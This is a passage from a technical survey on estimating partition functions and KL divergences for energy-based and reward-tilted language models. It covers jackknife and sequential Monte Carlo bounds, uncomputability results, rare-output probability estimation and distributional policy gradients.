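The coefficients add up to 1, so log Z survives. The bias terms contribute

−(2n − 1) c/n + 2(n − 1) c/(n − 1) = −2c + c/n + 2c = c/n

and the average of U_n is therefore about log Z + c/n, as far above the true value as T_n is below it. The midpoint of the two estimates is the jackknife estimate, so U_n simply applies the jackknife correction twice. To reduce noise, Deng and colleagues compute T_{n−1} by leaving out each sample in turn and averaging.

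The theorem is asymptotic. For any tolerance, once n is large enough, the average of T_n is below log Z and the average of U_n is above it, both within that tolerance. (The paper prints Z where it means log Z.) The lower bound holds for every n, by Jensen's inequality. The upper bound needs a large enough n, and how large depends on the energy function in a way that nobody can calculate in advance.

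### Perplexities on news and books

Deng and colleagues used CC-News, which has about 16 billion words of news, and the Toronto Book Corpus, which has about half a billion words of fiction. Each model predicted 40 tokens from the preceding 120. The table gives test perplexities for the experiments with a 24-layer base model. The ranges come from T_n and U_n with 100,000 samples.

| Model | News | Books |
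|---|---|---|
| Base model (203 million parameters) | 14.89 | 18.14 |
| Larger ordinary model (408 million) | 13.92 | 18.24 |
| Base + left-to-right energy (203 million) | 13.81–13.82 | 17.46–17.48 |
| Base + bidirectional energy (203 million) | 12.38–12.42 | – |
| Base + RoBERTa-Large energy (355 million) | 12.10–12.16 | 15.17–15.22 |

The bidirectional energies can use the whole continuation to evaluate any part of it. RoBERTa-Large, the network used in the last row, had also been trained on additional data.

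The widest range, 12.10 to 12.16, corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 nats in log Z. This gap looks reassuringly small, but it says less than it seems to. Expanding the leave-one-out formula shows that, as long as no single weight dominates,

U_n − T_n ≈ 1/(effective sample size) − 1/n

A gap of 0.2 nats therefore corresponds to an effective sample size of about five out of 100,000. The gap has the same weakness as the effective sample size, since it can be close to zero simply because the samples missed the important continuations.

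We can get a rough idea of the actual error from the normal example. On news, the RoBERTa-Large model gives human continuations 8.2 nats more log-probability than the base model. If the model matched human text perfectly, this would be its KL divergence from the base model, and it is close to the 8 nats of the normal example with s = 4. With 100,000 samples, a numerical calculation for that example gives an average gap of 0.15 nats between the upper and lower estimates, similar to the observed gap. The lower estimate is 0.19 nats too low on average, and the upper estimate is also too low, by 0.04 nats.

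This happens because the bias is not yet falling as 1/n. If it falls as n^(−a), the average of U_n is log Z plus (2a − 1) times the size of the bias, so the "upper" estimate lies above log Z only if the bias falls faster than 1/√n. In the normal example, it starts to fall that fast at roughly two million samples. The published range might therefore not contain the true perplexity, though if the example is representative, it would miss by only a few hundredths of a point.

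Such errors are far too small to affect the main comparison. The bidirectional energy of 203 million parameters would lose its lead over the larger ordinary model on news only if the estimate of log Z were 4.6 nats too low, which would mean that continuations missing from the 100,000 samples made up 99% of Z. An error of 0.29 nats would erase the left-to-right energy's much smaller lead.

Human judgments, which don't depend on log Z, support the same conclusion. Deng and colleagues asked people to choose between continuations of 333 news passages. The bidirectional model won 56% of its comparisons with the larger ordinary model. The left-to-right version won exactly half in an earlier comparison with 12-layer models. These judgments test the model and the sampling procedure together, because sampling from the joint model is approximate: it draws 10,000 base-model continuations and picks one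 according to its weight.

Deng and colleagues also compared their estimates with exact values. The probability of a single token is a ratio of two partition functions, one with the token fixed and one without, each summing over everything that could follow. Nothing follows the last of the 40 positions, so the sum there has only 50,096 terms and can be computed exactly. The estimates, from 20,000 samples, agreed closely with the exact values. This rules out a gross mistake, but the last position is also the easiest, because the sum is short and the energy has little left to correct. Deng and colleagues warn that the estimates may be biased even when the gap between the upper and lower estimates closes.

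### Other ways to use an energy

A model can avoid the sum over whole texts by normalizing one variable at a time. Nash and Durkan (2019), in *Autoregressive Energy Machines*, do this for continuous data, giving each variable its own energy and constant conditional on the earlier ones. Twenty samples were enough to estimate each constant, and the estimates agreed well with numerical integration. They illustrate the advantage with a normal target of standard deviation 1 and a proposal of standard deviation 1.25. The KL divergence grows from 0.04 nats in one dimension to 4.3 nats in 100 dimensions, where exp(KL) is about 75, so twenty samples are no longer enough.

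An ordinary language model normalizes each next-token distribution exactly by summing over the vocabulary. A residual model adds a score for the whole text, so normalizing it requires a sum over all possible texts.

The residual form has since spread to diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once but choose them independently, so the tokens may not fit together. *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation* (Xu, Geffner and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each step's distribution by the exponential of an energy computed from the whole sequence. Each step then has its own partition function, for texts of 1,024 tokens, and the perplexity is again an estimate. In one version, the energy comes from an ordinary language model, so the target is that model's own distribution over the missing tokens, and the diffusion model serves as a fast proposal.

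### The upper estimate with too few samples

The pass-or-fail example with p = 0.01 and λ = 5 shows what happens to U_n when n is small. With eight samples, the average of T_8 is 0.231 and the average of T_7 is 0.212, so the average of U_8 is

15 × 0.231 − 14 × 0.212 ≈ 0.50

The supposed upper estimate is 0.503 with unrounded values, while the true log Z is 0.91. The estimate is too low by almost half the true value because eight samples are far too few for the bias to behave like c/n.

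Individual runs are even less informative. In the many runs without a pass, both estimates are exactly 0. A run with one pass gives U_8 = 6.60, although log Z cannot exceed 5 with this reward.

The average of U_n rises above log Z at n = 29, when three quarters of runs still have no pass. By n = 1,000 the average is 0.018 nats above log Z, as the theory predicts. But individual runs vary far more than that, and U_n falls below log Z in 46% of them. So U_n is an upper bound on log Z only on average, and only once n is large enough. This is less of a problem for perplexity, since averaging over thousands of passages removes most of the noise, but U_n is a poor basis for judging log Z on a single prompt.

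Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues (2026), in *TUBE*, get an upper estimate whose average is valid for every n. They use the tangent to the logarithm at a guess ψ:

log Z ≤ log ψ + Z/ψ − 1

The right side is linear in Z, so replacing Z with the unbiased estimate Ẑ doesn't change its average. The guess ψ can come from another model or from a separate batch of samples, but it must not depend on the samples used for Ẑ. The closer ψ is to Z, the tighter the bound. Ivanov and colleagues developed this for diffusion language models, whose probability for a text is an average over many orders in which the tokens can be filled in. Having both upper and lower bounds let them show that the models they tested, which generate text in blocks, fit their data worse than an ordinary autoregressive model.

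In the pass-or-fail example, with eight samples for ψ and eight more for Ẑ, the tangent estimate averages 1.52 nats, which is above 0.91, as guaranteed. However, 85% of runs have no pass in either batch and return 0, so the whole average comes from rare runs with very large values. In the normal example with s = 4, the estimate would have a standard deviation of more than 9 nats even with a perfect guess and 100,000 samples.

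The tangent corrects the average but can't add information missing from the samples. If no sampled response passes, the data are the same as they would be if the base model never passed. Exact samples from the target would solve this, but we have only base-model samples.

### Models whose partition function no algorithm can compute

So far the obstacle has been the number of samples, but some models pose a more fundamental problem. Researchers had proposed energy-based models partly because they can express more than autoregressive ones. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2021) argues that autoregressive models cannot capture some distributions however much data and computation go into training them. However, *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) proves that if a family of energy-based models is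 expressive enough, no algorithm can compute Z for every member, even though Z is finite and the weight of any single string is quick to compute.

The proof turns a computer program into a model. Take any program that needs no input, and give every string x of zeros and ones the weight

(1/3)^(length of x + 1)

There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so these weights add up to 1. We then add a number k to the weight of any string that is a complete record of the program running and halting. Checking such a record is fast, and a deterministic program has at most one. Z is therefore 1 + k if the program halts and 1 if it runs forever. An algorithm that could compute Z for every such model would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

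Approximation doesn't help. If k = 100, Z is either 1 or 101. An estimate within a factor of ten is at most 10 in the first case and at least 10.1 in the second, so it still reveals whether the program halts. A randomized algorithm that always finishes doesn't help either, because it can use only finitely many coin flips, and a deterministic algorithm could try all the outcomes and take the majority answer.

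Lin and McCarthy also show that transformers can represent these models, assuming unlimited numerical precision, a modified position encoding and no limit on length. It follows that no algorithm can always decide which of two such models is closer to a given distribution, the question researchers try to answer by comparing perplexities.

### What the theorem means for sampling

The theorem is consistent with importance sampling being unbiased, because a sampler that can draw strings of any length has no fixed limit on its coin flips. If we use the weights (1/3)^(length + 1) as the proposal, the average of Ẑ is exactly 1 + k for a program that halts. But the estimate is useless in practice. If the record of the run has L symbols, the sampler draws it once in 3^(L+1) draws on average, and no computable formula limits L in terms of the size of the program. This is the rare-pass problem again,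 with no computable lower limit on the pass rate.

Lin and McCarthy build a model from a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. With k = 1, Z is 1 if the axioms are consistent and 2 if they are not. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms, if consistent, cannot settle which value is correct. Lin and McCarthy show that, in that case, no autoregressive proposal has a provable finite bound on the variance of its importance sampling estimate.

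A limit on the variance would force the proposal to give any halting record at least some known probability. Only short strings can have that much probability, so one could check them all and determine whether a halting record exists. Rejection sampling fails for the same reason, since it needs a provable limit on the weights.

The result is about what can be proved and does not imply that the variance is large. If the axioms are consistent, no halting record exists and the simple weights are a perfect proposal with zero variance, but no one can prove this from the axioms. Similarly, a practitioner whose weights all look the same cannot rule out a huge one among the responses not yet drawn.

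### Bounded rewards

Bounding the reward makes log Z computable. In the proof, the halting record has an importance weight of 1 + k × 3^(L+1) relative to the simple weights, so its λr is about 1.1 nats per symbol in the record, and no upper bound holds for all programs. If every reward lies between r_min and r_max, log Z lies between λr_min and λr_max, as shown earlier, and an algorithm can make this range as narrow as we like.

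Lin and McCarthy show that Z is computable if no string's weight exceeds its probability under some autoregressive model. A reward-tilted model meets this condition once all its weights are divided by exp(λ r_max). The algorithm adds up the weights of all strings up to some length, and stops when the base model's probability of producing a longer string is below the permitted error. Limiting the length also makes Z computable, whatever the reward, so Lin and McCarthy's uncomputability theorem doesn't apply to the 40-token continuations of Deng and colleagues.

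If the maximum reward is known, base-model samples can also give a valid upper bound. For example, if eight responses to a prompt all fail, the pass rate is below 0.31 with 95% confidence. With λ = 5, log Z is then below 3.85. This bound is loose, but unlike U_8, which is 0 in this case, it accounts for passing responses that the samples may have missed.

If λr has a range of R nats, the relative variance of a single base-model weight is at most sinh²(R/2), which is about exp(R)/4 when R is large. The following sample sizes guarantee a standard error of at most 10% of Z.

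| Range of λr (nats) | Samples in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 2 | 140 |
| 5 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 550,000 |
| 20 | 12 billion |

The worst case is a pass-or-fail reward with one particular pass rate, which is 0.7% for R = 5. The running example has a pass rate of 1%, so it is nearly as hard as a reward with this range can be.

Other algorithms can do better on particular problems, but probably not on all of them. The summation algorithm would have to enumerate every possible continuation, which is infeasible even for the 40-token models. Lin and McCarthy note that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no randomized method can guarantee a good approximation in polynomial time for every expressive model, even when only finitely many strings have nonzero weight.

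## Toxic stories from a small model: two-sided bounds from sequential Monte Carlo

Reversed annealing chains use an exact target sample to bound log Z from above. Zhao and colleagues get the same kind of bound from sequential Monte Carlo, which compares partial responses as the model generates them. They test it on a 33-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. The model so rarely generates clearly toxic text that finding one example can take hundreds of thousands of samples.

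### Choosing among unfinished responses

Plain importance sampling weighs only complete responses. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of N unfinished ones, called particles, and drops the weak ones along the way. To compare them it needs a twist function ψ_t, which gives a positive score to any partial response y_{1:t}, the first t tokens. Each step has three parts:

1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from a proposal q.
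2. Give each particle the incremental weight

   w_t = [π₀(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) / q(y_t | y_{1:t−1})] × ψ_t(y_{1:t}) / ψ_{t−1}(y_{1:t−1})

3. Resample: draw N particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Particles with high weights tend to be copied several times, and many with low weights disappear.

The method starts from ψ₀ = 1. At the last token T, the true value exp(λr) takes the place of ψ_T. The estimate of the partition function is the product of the average weights:

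Ẑ = Π_t [(1/N) Σ_i w_t(i)], for t = 1, …, T

Each average estimates how much the partition function grows from one step to the next, as in annealing, but here each step adds a token to the response instead of changing the reward weight. Without resampling, the twists cancel in the product of each response's incremental weights, and averaging these products gives the ordinary importance sampling estimate.

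The estimate is unbiased for any positive twist functions. Resampling gives each particle, on average, a number of copies equal to its weight divided by the average weight, and the estimate multiplies the average weight back in. Poor twists therefore make the estimate noisier but don't change its average, Z. Jensen's and Markov's inequalities apply as before, so log Ẑ is below log Z on average and rarely far above it.

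### What a twist function should predict

The best twist for a partial response is the average of exp(λr) over all the ways the base model might finish it:

ψ*_t(y_{1:t}) = Σ π₀(rest | y_{1:t}) exp(λ r(whole response))

This is a partition function for the remaining text, and before the first token it equals Z. Its logarithm divided by λ is the optimal value V⋆ of an unfinished response. A good twist function therefore predicts future reward, giving most weight to the best possible endings.

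The pass-or-fail example with p = 0.01 and λ = 5 shows the effect. Suppose one response in ten opens with a sound approach, a tenth of those pass, and no others do. The best twist is 0.9 + 0.1 × 148.4 = 15.7 for a sound opening and 1 for any other. If we draw eight openings from the base model, resample them once and let the base model finish them, 26% of runs include a pass, compared with 8% for eight independent responses. The average of log Ẑ rises from 0.23 to 0.45, still well below the true value of 0.91. Most of the remaining bias comes from the 43% of runs in which none of the eight openings is sound, because resampling can only copy openings already drawn.

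The twists can also improve the proposal itself. Zhao and colleagues show that the proposal with the least variable incremental weights is

q(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ∝ π₀(y_t | y_{1:t−1}) ψ_t(y_{1:t})

which they call the twist-induced proposal. Normalizing it takes only a sum over the vocabulary, provided that the network computes the twists of all possible next tokens at once. The incremental weight is then the same whichever token comes up. The last token needs an approximation, because running a separate reward model on every possible final token would cost too much. They use a learned ψ_T in the proposal and correct the weight by the factor exp(λr)/ψ_T.

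In the example, this proposal chooses a sound opening 64% of the time, and every particle's first weight is exactly Z. If the base model still writes the endings, 41% of runs include a pass and the average of log Ẑ is 0.58. If exact twists also guide the endings, every run returns exactly Z.

Exact twists aren't available for a real model, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate them. Their method, contrastive twist learning, trains the twists to make π₀ψ_t, once normalized, match the distribution of the first t tokens of target responses, for every t. Each update raises the twists on the beginnings of target responses and lowers them on the beginnings that the current twists make likely. When exact target samples take too much computation to draw, they use the model's own samples, weighted by the true reward.

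### A lower and an upper bound

For plain importance sampling, both bounds come from comparing two ways of collecting a batch of N responses. In the first, all N come from the proposal. Let F be the probability of a given batch. In the second, an exact target sample goes into one randomly chosen position and the proposal fills the other N − 1. Let B be the batch's probability under this procedure. The two probabilities differ only in that one position, where π⋆ replaces q, so averaging over the N possible positions gives

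B/F = (1/N) Σ_i π⋆(y_i)/q(y_i) = Ẑ/Z

Taking logarithms and averaging over batches of each kind, we get

average of log Ẑ over ordinary batches = log Z − KL(F ‖ B)

average of log Ẑ over batches with an exact sample = log Z + KL(B ‖ F)

The first line is the familiar lower bound and the second is the upper bound. Both use the same formula for Ẑ and differ only in how the batch is collected. As with reversed annealing chains, the upper estimate is rarely much too low.

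With p = 0.01, λ = 5 and eight responses, the lower bound averages 0.23 nats and the upper bound averages 1.89, while the true value is 0.91. With 1,000 responses, the averages are 0.89 and 0.92. The upper bound still needs only one exact sample per batch.

For the sequential version, Zhao and colleagues first draw a complete exact sample from the target. At every step, one randomly chosen particle holds the beginning of that sample. The other N − 1 particles go through resampling and extension as usual, and resampling may copy the exact sample's beginning into some of them if its weight is high. Nearly all the factors in B/F cancel, leaving Ẑ/Z, where Ẑ is given by the product formula, so the same two lines hold.

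### What the gap certifies

The difference between the two bounds is KL(F ‖ B) + KL(B ‖ F), which compares distributions over whole batches. A user usually cares about a single response, picked from the batch with probability proportional to its weight. When a batch contains an exact sample, each response's normalized weight is the probability that it is that sample. A pick from such a batch therefore follows the target distribution exactly, while a pick from an ordinary batch follows some other distribution, π_N.

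Applying the same random operation to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. This fact, the data processing inequality, gives

KL(π_N ‖ π⋆) + KL(π⋆ ‖ π_N) ≤ upper bound − lower bound

In the example with eight responses, the gap is 1.66 nats and the two divergences add up to 1.54, so the certificate is nearly exact. The same guarantee applies to annealed samples.

In practice, both bounds are averages over a limited number of runs. If a kind of response makes up 5% of the target, 20 exact samples miss it 36% of the time, and the measured gap can then be too small. The estimate of log Z would be off by only about 0.05 nats, but KL(π⋆ ‖ π_N) could be much larger than it seems.

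### Where the exact sample comes from

As in the earlier pass-or-fail example, rejection sampling is the most direct way to draw exact samples from the target. When the target contains only acceptable texts, each sample takes 1/Z attempts on average. If the reward factor exp(λr) is a probability, such as a classifier's probability that a text is toxic, rejection sampling keeps each text with that probability.

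A second source of exact target samples requires only one draw, but it works only for infilling, where the model has to write a passage that fits between a given beginning and a given continuation. Here exp(λr) is the base model's probability of the continuation after the passage. Zhao and colleagues let the base model write 25 tokens after a fixed prompt and treat the last ten as the given continuation. The first 15 are then an exact sample from the target for that continuation, for the same reason that parameters used to simulate data are an exact posterior sample for the simulated data. Because the base model generates the continuation, this method can't be used to bound log Z for a continuation of one's own choosing.

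### The threshold experiment

The first test uses the prompt "Once upon a time, there was a", followed by ten generated tokens. A text counts as toxic if the classifier's score for "non-toxic" is −5 or lower, which corresponds to a probability of toxicity above 99%. Z is the base model's probability of generating a toxic text. Zhao and colleagues ran each method 20 times at each number of particles, using a different exact sample for each upper bound.

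Plain sampling from the base model usually found no toxic text. The estimate is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so they added 10⁻¹⁶ to every reward factor, and this constant alone puts the lower bound at about −36. The batch for the upper bound always includes the exact sample, but with base-model proposals that is usually the only toxic text, so Ẑ is about 1/N. For N = 1,000 this gives an upper bound of about −6.9, almost 30 nats above the lower bound. If one text in 300,000 is toxic, the true log Z is −12.6.

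With learned twists and resampling, the base-model proposal gave tight bounds as the number of particles grew. The twist-induced proposal needed orders of magnitude fewer particles. It worked equally well with and without resampling, because the twists had already influenced the choice of every token. This agrees with the small example, where guiding the opening helped more than copying good openings afterwards.

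These particle counts exclude training the twist network, which took 5,000 updates with batches of 1,000 particles, or about five million sampled texts. If one base-model text in 300,000 is toxic, five million plain samples would contain about 17 toxic ones and estimate Z with a standard error of roughly 25%, or a quarter of a nat in log Z. Training twists is therefore hard to justify for a single estimate of Z on one prompt. It is worthwhile when someone needs many toxic samples or a sampler whose quality they can certify.

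The threshold also makes training difficult. If no text in a batch meets it, all the weights used to approximate target samples are zero, so the network learns nothing until the first toxic text turns up by chance.

### Measuring trained models with log Z

Once log Z is known, it can be used to measure the divergence between any trained policy and its target in both directions. For this test, Zhao and colleagues replaced the threshold with a smoother target, proportional to the base model's probability of a text times the classifier's probability that the text is toxic. In our notation, the reward is the logarithm of the toxicity probability and λ = 1. The texts were 20 tokens long.

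They compared twist-induced proposals with two trained policies, one from PPO and one from distributional policy gradient (DPG), which trains a policy to cover the target. They also compared contrastive learning with three other ways of training twists. Soft Q-learning enforces consistency between the twists of successive tokens, SIXO learns to distinguish the beginnings of target responses from those of base-model responses, and FUDGE learns to predict from a beginning whether the finished text will qualify.

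| Method | KL from policy to target, KL(π ‖ π⋆) | KL from target to policy, KL(π⋆ ‖ π) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 ± 0.05 | 1.07 ± 0.02 | 2.18 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 1.52 ± 0.09 | 1.42 ± 0.03 | 2.94 |
| SIXO twists | 1.71 ± 0.06 | 1.98 ± 0.04 | 3.69 |
| FUDGE twists | 3.24 ± 0.26 | 2.00 ± 0.13 | 5.24 |
| DPG | 1.09 ± 0.05 | 1.12 ± 0.03 | 2.21 |
| PPO | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 1.32 ± 0.04 | 2.30 |

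All figures are in nats, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals over five training runs. PPO has the lowest divergence in the first column, which its training minimizes. Contrastive twists and DPG do best in the second, which grows when a policy drops whole kinds of target response. Comparing the methods on the first column alone would favor PPO despite its weaker coverage.

To estimate log Z, Zhao and colleagues computed upper and lower bounds four times for each trained model, using 500 samples each time, and averaged the midpoints. They then used the median of these averages across all methods and runs as a common value. The bounds were generally close together. An error in the common value would raise every entry in one column and lower every entry in the other by the same amount. It wouldn't change the ranking of methods within a column, and it cancels in the sum of the two columns,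 so these comparisons don't depend on log Z. The size of each divergence and any comparison across columns do depend on it. For example, PPO's two divergences would be equal if the estimate of log Z were 0.17 nats too low.

The second column also required 2,000 exact target samples, which took several hours of rejection sampling. This was probably the most compute-intensive part of the evaluation, and a practitioner would usually have to work with far fewer samples.

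Two more tasks gave different rankings. For one-star product reviews written by GPT-2 Medium (about 350 million parameters), contrastive twists were best in both directions, at 0.55 and 0.47 nats, and PPO was worst, at 1.04 and 0.87. Infilling was much harder. DPG did best, with average divergences of 13.3 nats from policy to target and 4.9 from target to policy, against 19.4 and 14.1 for PPO and 23.9 and 8.9 for contrastive twists. Exact samples were available for training in this task, and DPG used them most effectively, while PPO's training used none. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPG may be better when exact samples are available and contrastive twists when they are not.

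### Limits of the method

The models are small, and the texts with measured bounds are at most 20 tokens long. Every experiment fits on a single graphics card. The derivation does not depend on size, but a larger model with better safety training would write toxic text far less often, which would make both the exact samples and the first training signals harder to find.

Zhao and colleagues also trained twists for a strong tilt, the tenth power of the toxicity probability (λ = 10), but gave no upper bound, saying that exact samples are no longer available. That seems too strong for this reward, because the tenth power of a probability still lies between 0 and 1, so rejection sampling can keep each text with that probability. A text that passes the 99% threshold would be kept at least nine times in ten. For texts of the same length, an exact sample should therefore take little more computation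 than in the threshold experiment, where exact sampling is slow but possible.

Rejection sampling has no valid acceptance probability if the reward model's highest possible score, r_max, is unknown. Even when r_max is known, the method takes exp(λ r_max)/Z attempts on average. This number grows with λ and approaches one over the base model's probability of a top-scoring response.

However tight the bounds are, log Z measures how much of the base model's writing the classifier rates as toxic, whether or not a person would agree. For example, one of the stories for λ = 10 is about a girl who gets her thumb stuck in her shoe and has to go to the hospital. The classifier gives it an 88% chance of being toxic, probably because of words like "suck" and "hurt".

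### Constraints, ensembles and training against bad outputs

Later work has mostly kept the sampler and the lower bound but dropped the upper bound. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. Grammars and programs that check partial outputs replace the learned twists, so no training is needed.

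Loula and colleagues have no exact samples and estimate

log Z − KL(π_alg ‖ π⋆)

where π_alg is the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. Since log Z is the same for every algorithm on the same problem, differences in this quantity are differences in KL divergence. But the absolute divergence remains unknown, and comparisons between problems are meaningless because each has its own Z. Loula and colleagues therefore picked one representative problem from each of their four domains and ran each algorithm 100 times with ten particles. Sampling with only the grammar's token-by-token restrictions, without importance weights, was clearly further from the target in all four. Resampling brought a further improvement for data science code and planning goals, but made no significant difference for queries and molecules. One problem per domain is thin evidence, although the pattern broadly matched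 accuracy on the full test sets.

*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* uses the average of log Ẑ in a similar way. Its target combines two language models' probabilities for a whole text, for example by multiplying them or taking the smaller one. The data processing argument shows that the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z − KL(π_N ‖ π⋆). Since log Z is fixed for a given problem, a higher average means a lower upper bound on the divergence. To compare across problems, the paper rescales the values within each one. Runs with higher values mostly had higher accuracy for products and minimums, but the correlations for sums and maximums were weak and mostly negative.

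The weighted average of two models is a special case because its probabilities already add up to 1. Z is therefore 1 and log Z is 0, so the negative of the average log Ẑ is an upper bound on the divergence itself, and computing it requires no exact samples. The paper also explains that better sampling can't improve accuracy here, because a perfect sampler's expected accuracy is the weighted average of the two models' accuracies.

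Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a proposal to find low-reward responses and then make the main model less likely to write them. This requires samples weighted towards low rewards, but it doesn't require Z, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. They measure the remaining rate of bad outputs by counting them among samples drawn directly from the model. In the smaller of their two main settings, they draw five responses to each of 10,000 prompts, so an average rate much below one in 50,000 would probably look like zero. Importance sampling with their trained proposal could in principle estimate much lower rates. They do compute the exact probability in a toy case with two-token outputs, where about 50,000 evaluations of the model cover every possible output.

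### Other ways to estimate the probability of a rare output

Related research keeps the output deterministic and draws the input at random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimate how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's top choice. They use transformers with one, two and four layers and choose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method may run the model 65,536 times, which is too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The reference values come from 4.3 billion runs. A token with probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in those runs, so its reference value is uncertain by about half.

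Two of their methods use importance sampling over prompts. One raises the probability of each input token separately, according to how much gradients predict it favors the target output. The other tilts the distribution of whole prompts by the exponential of the target token's score and samples from it with Metropolis-Hastings moves, so its proposal is a reward-tilted distribution. Both methods need to find some prompts that produce the target token.

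Their main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need to find prompts that produce the token. It splits the model's final internal state for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Recombining the parts from n prompts gives n² artificial states, or 4.3 billion for 65,536 prompts, and the estimate is the share of these states that would produce the token. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, so the estimate can be biased in either direction, and Markov's inequality no longer limits overestimates.

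Importance sampling did better overall in these tests, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But many estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule can't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a scoring rule that remains finite at zero and lets the user set how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

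They also propose a new estimator that works much like sequential Monte Carlo. It starts with a population of internal states and raises a threshold on the target token's score in stages. At each stage it discards the states below the threshold, copies the survivors and moves the copies at random, guided by gradients. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survive each stage. This avoids most estimates of zero. But the random moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's internal states, so even a perfect run estimates the probability under that distribution, not under real prompts.

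The best estimator depends on how errors are scored. When under- and overestimates count about equally, the staged method beats quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, quadratic logit decomposition can win because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's original rule penalizes underestimates more heavily, with a penalty of 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. That preference may be reasonable for a safety audit, but it rewards upward bias, and the log-mean estimate is biased downward.

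## Distributional policy gradients: estimates from the policy being trained

The policy being trained can serve as the proposal for estimating Z. As it approaches the target, the importance weights become more equal, and the same number of samples gives a better estimate. In the normal example with s = 4, estimating Z from a policy trained to the tilted distribution at half the full reward weight is equivalent to the s = 2 case. With eight samples, this reduces the average shortfall in log Z from 4.1 nats to 0.6.

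The gain can be larger with a filter, which keeps acceptable responses and gives the rest zero probability. Suppose the base model includes a required word in one text out of 1,000. Estimating Z with a standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 samples from the base model, but only 100 from a policy that includes the word half the time, if the texts with the word have the same relative probabilities under both.

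Distributional policy gradient (DPG) is the oldest of a family of methods that work this way. It covered the target better than PPO in the toxic story tests.

### The gradient and where 1/Z enters

DPG minimizes KL(π⋆ ‖ π), often called the forward KL divergence. Written out, it is

KL(π⋆ ‖ π) = average under π⋆ of log π⋆ − average under π⋆ of log π

Only the last term depends on the policy's parameters, so the gradient is

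∇KL(π⋆ ‖ π) = − average under π⋆ of ∇log π

Supervised training on target responses would follow this gradient, but target responses are usually hard to get. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models*, therefore draw responses from the policy and correct with importance weights:

∇KL(π⋆ ‖ π) = −(1/Z) × average under π of w ∇log π, where w = π₀ exp(λr)/π

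This resembles an ordinary policy gradient with w in place of the reward. Unlike the reward, which is fixed for a given response, w falls as the response becomes more probable under the policy. When the policy matches the target, w equals Z for every response.

Since ∇log π averages to zero under π, we can subtract 1 from w/Z without changing the average gradient. Each response then contributes zero to the gradient when π equals the target, so the noise in the gradient disappears along with the error in Ẑ.

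### A single target and a running average

Parshakova and colleagues work without prompts, so there is one target and one Z. The factor 1/Z scales every step by the same constant, so they absorb it into the learning rate. Sampling from the constantly changing policy made training unstable, so they sample from a fixed proposal q and replace it with the current policy only when the policy does better than q on validation data.

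They tested this on binary strings of 30 symbols that all contain a certain pattern. A base model trained on 500 strings mostly failed to learn the pattern, and the DPG policy produced it about 280 times as often. The policy's cross-entropy on test strings was at most 2% higher than that of a policy trained on exact target samples, which rejection sampling can supply in this simple setting.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, apply the method to GPT-2, with constraints on words, topics and sentiment. They have no validation data from the target, so they decide when to replace q by estimating the divergence itself from q's samples:

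KL(π⋆ ‖ π) = −log Z + (1/Z) × average under q of (π₀ exp(λr)/q) log(π₀ exp(λr)/π)

Distributional policy gradients estimate Z by averaging the estimates from all batches so far. Each batch gives an unbiased estimate whatever the proposal, so the running average is also unbiased, even though earlier samples helped determine later proposals. The logarithm of the running average still underestimates log Z on average.

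The decision to replace q doesn't depend on Z. If we subtract the estimated divergence for q from the one for π, log Z cancels, and the remaining factor 1/Z can't change the sign. Z does affect the reported size of the divergence, and it would affect the decision under an alternative criterion that Khalifa and colleagues tried, total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities.

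They point out that the running average benefits from every sample produced during training. But giving all samples equal weight can waste much of the gain from a better proposal. In the required-word example, suppose half the samples come from the base model and half from the policy that includes the word half the time. The overall average then has 250 times the variance of an average over the policy's samples alone. The old samples are still worth keeping because they may include responses the policy no longer produces.

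Across 17 constraints, the estimated divergence from the target fell steadily and ended lower than with plain reinforcement learning or PPO with a KL penalty. The policies still fell short of their targets, so the weights never become quite equal in practice. After 30,000 steps, some samples still violated the constraints. In a separate experiment with biographies, the share about women rose from 7.4% to 36.7%, short of the 50% target.

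### One partition function per prompt

With many prompts, the factor 1/Z(x) can't be absorbed into the learning rate because it varies by prompt. Replacing it with a constant gives the gradient of a different objective, which weights each prompt's divergence by Z(x). A prompt with a pass rate of 0.4 then gets 40 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.01. A policy that matched every target exactly would minimize both objectives, but a model with limited training would improve mainly on prompts that the base model already handles well.

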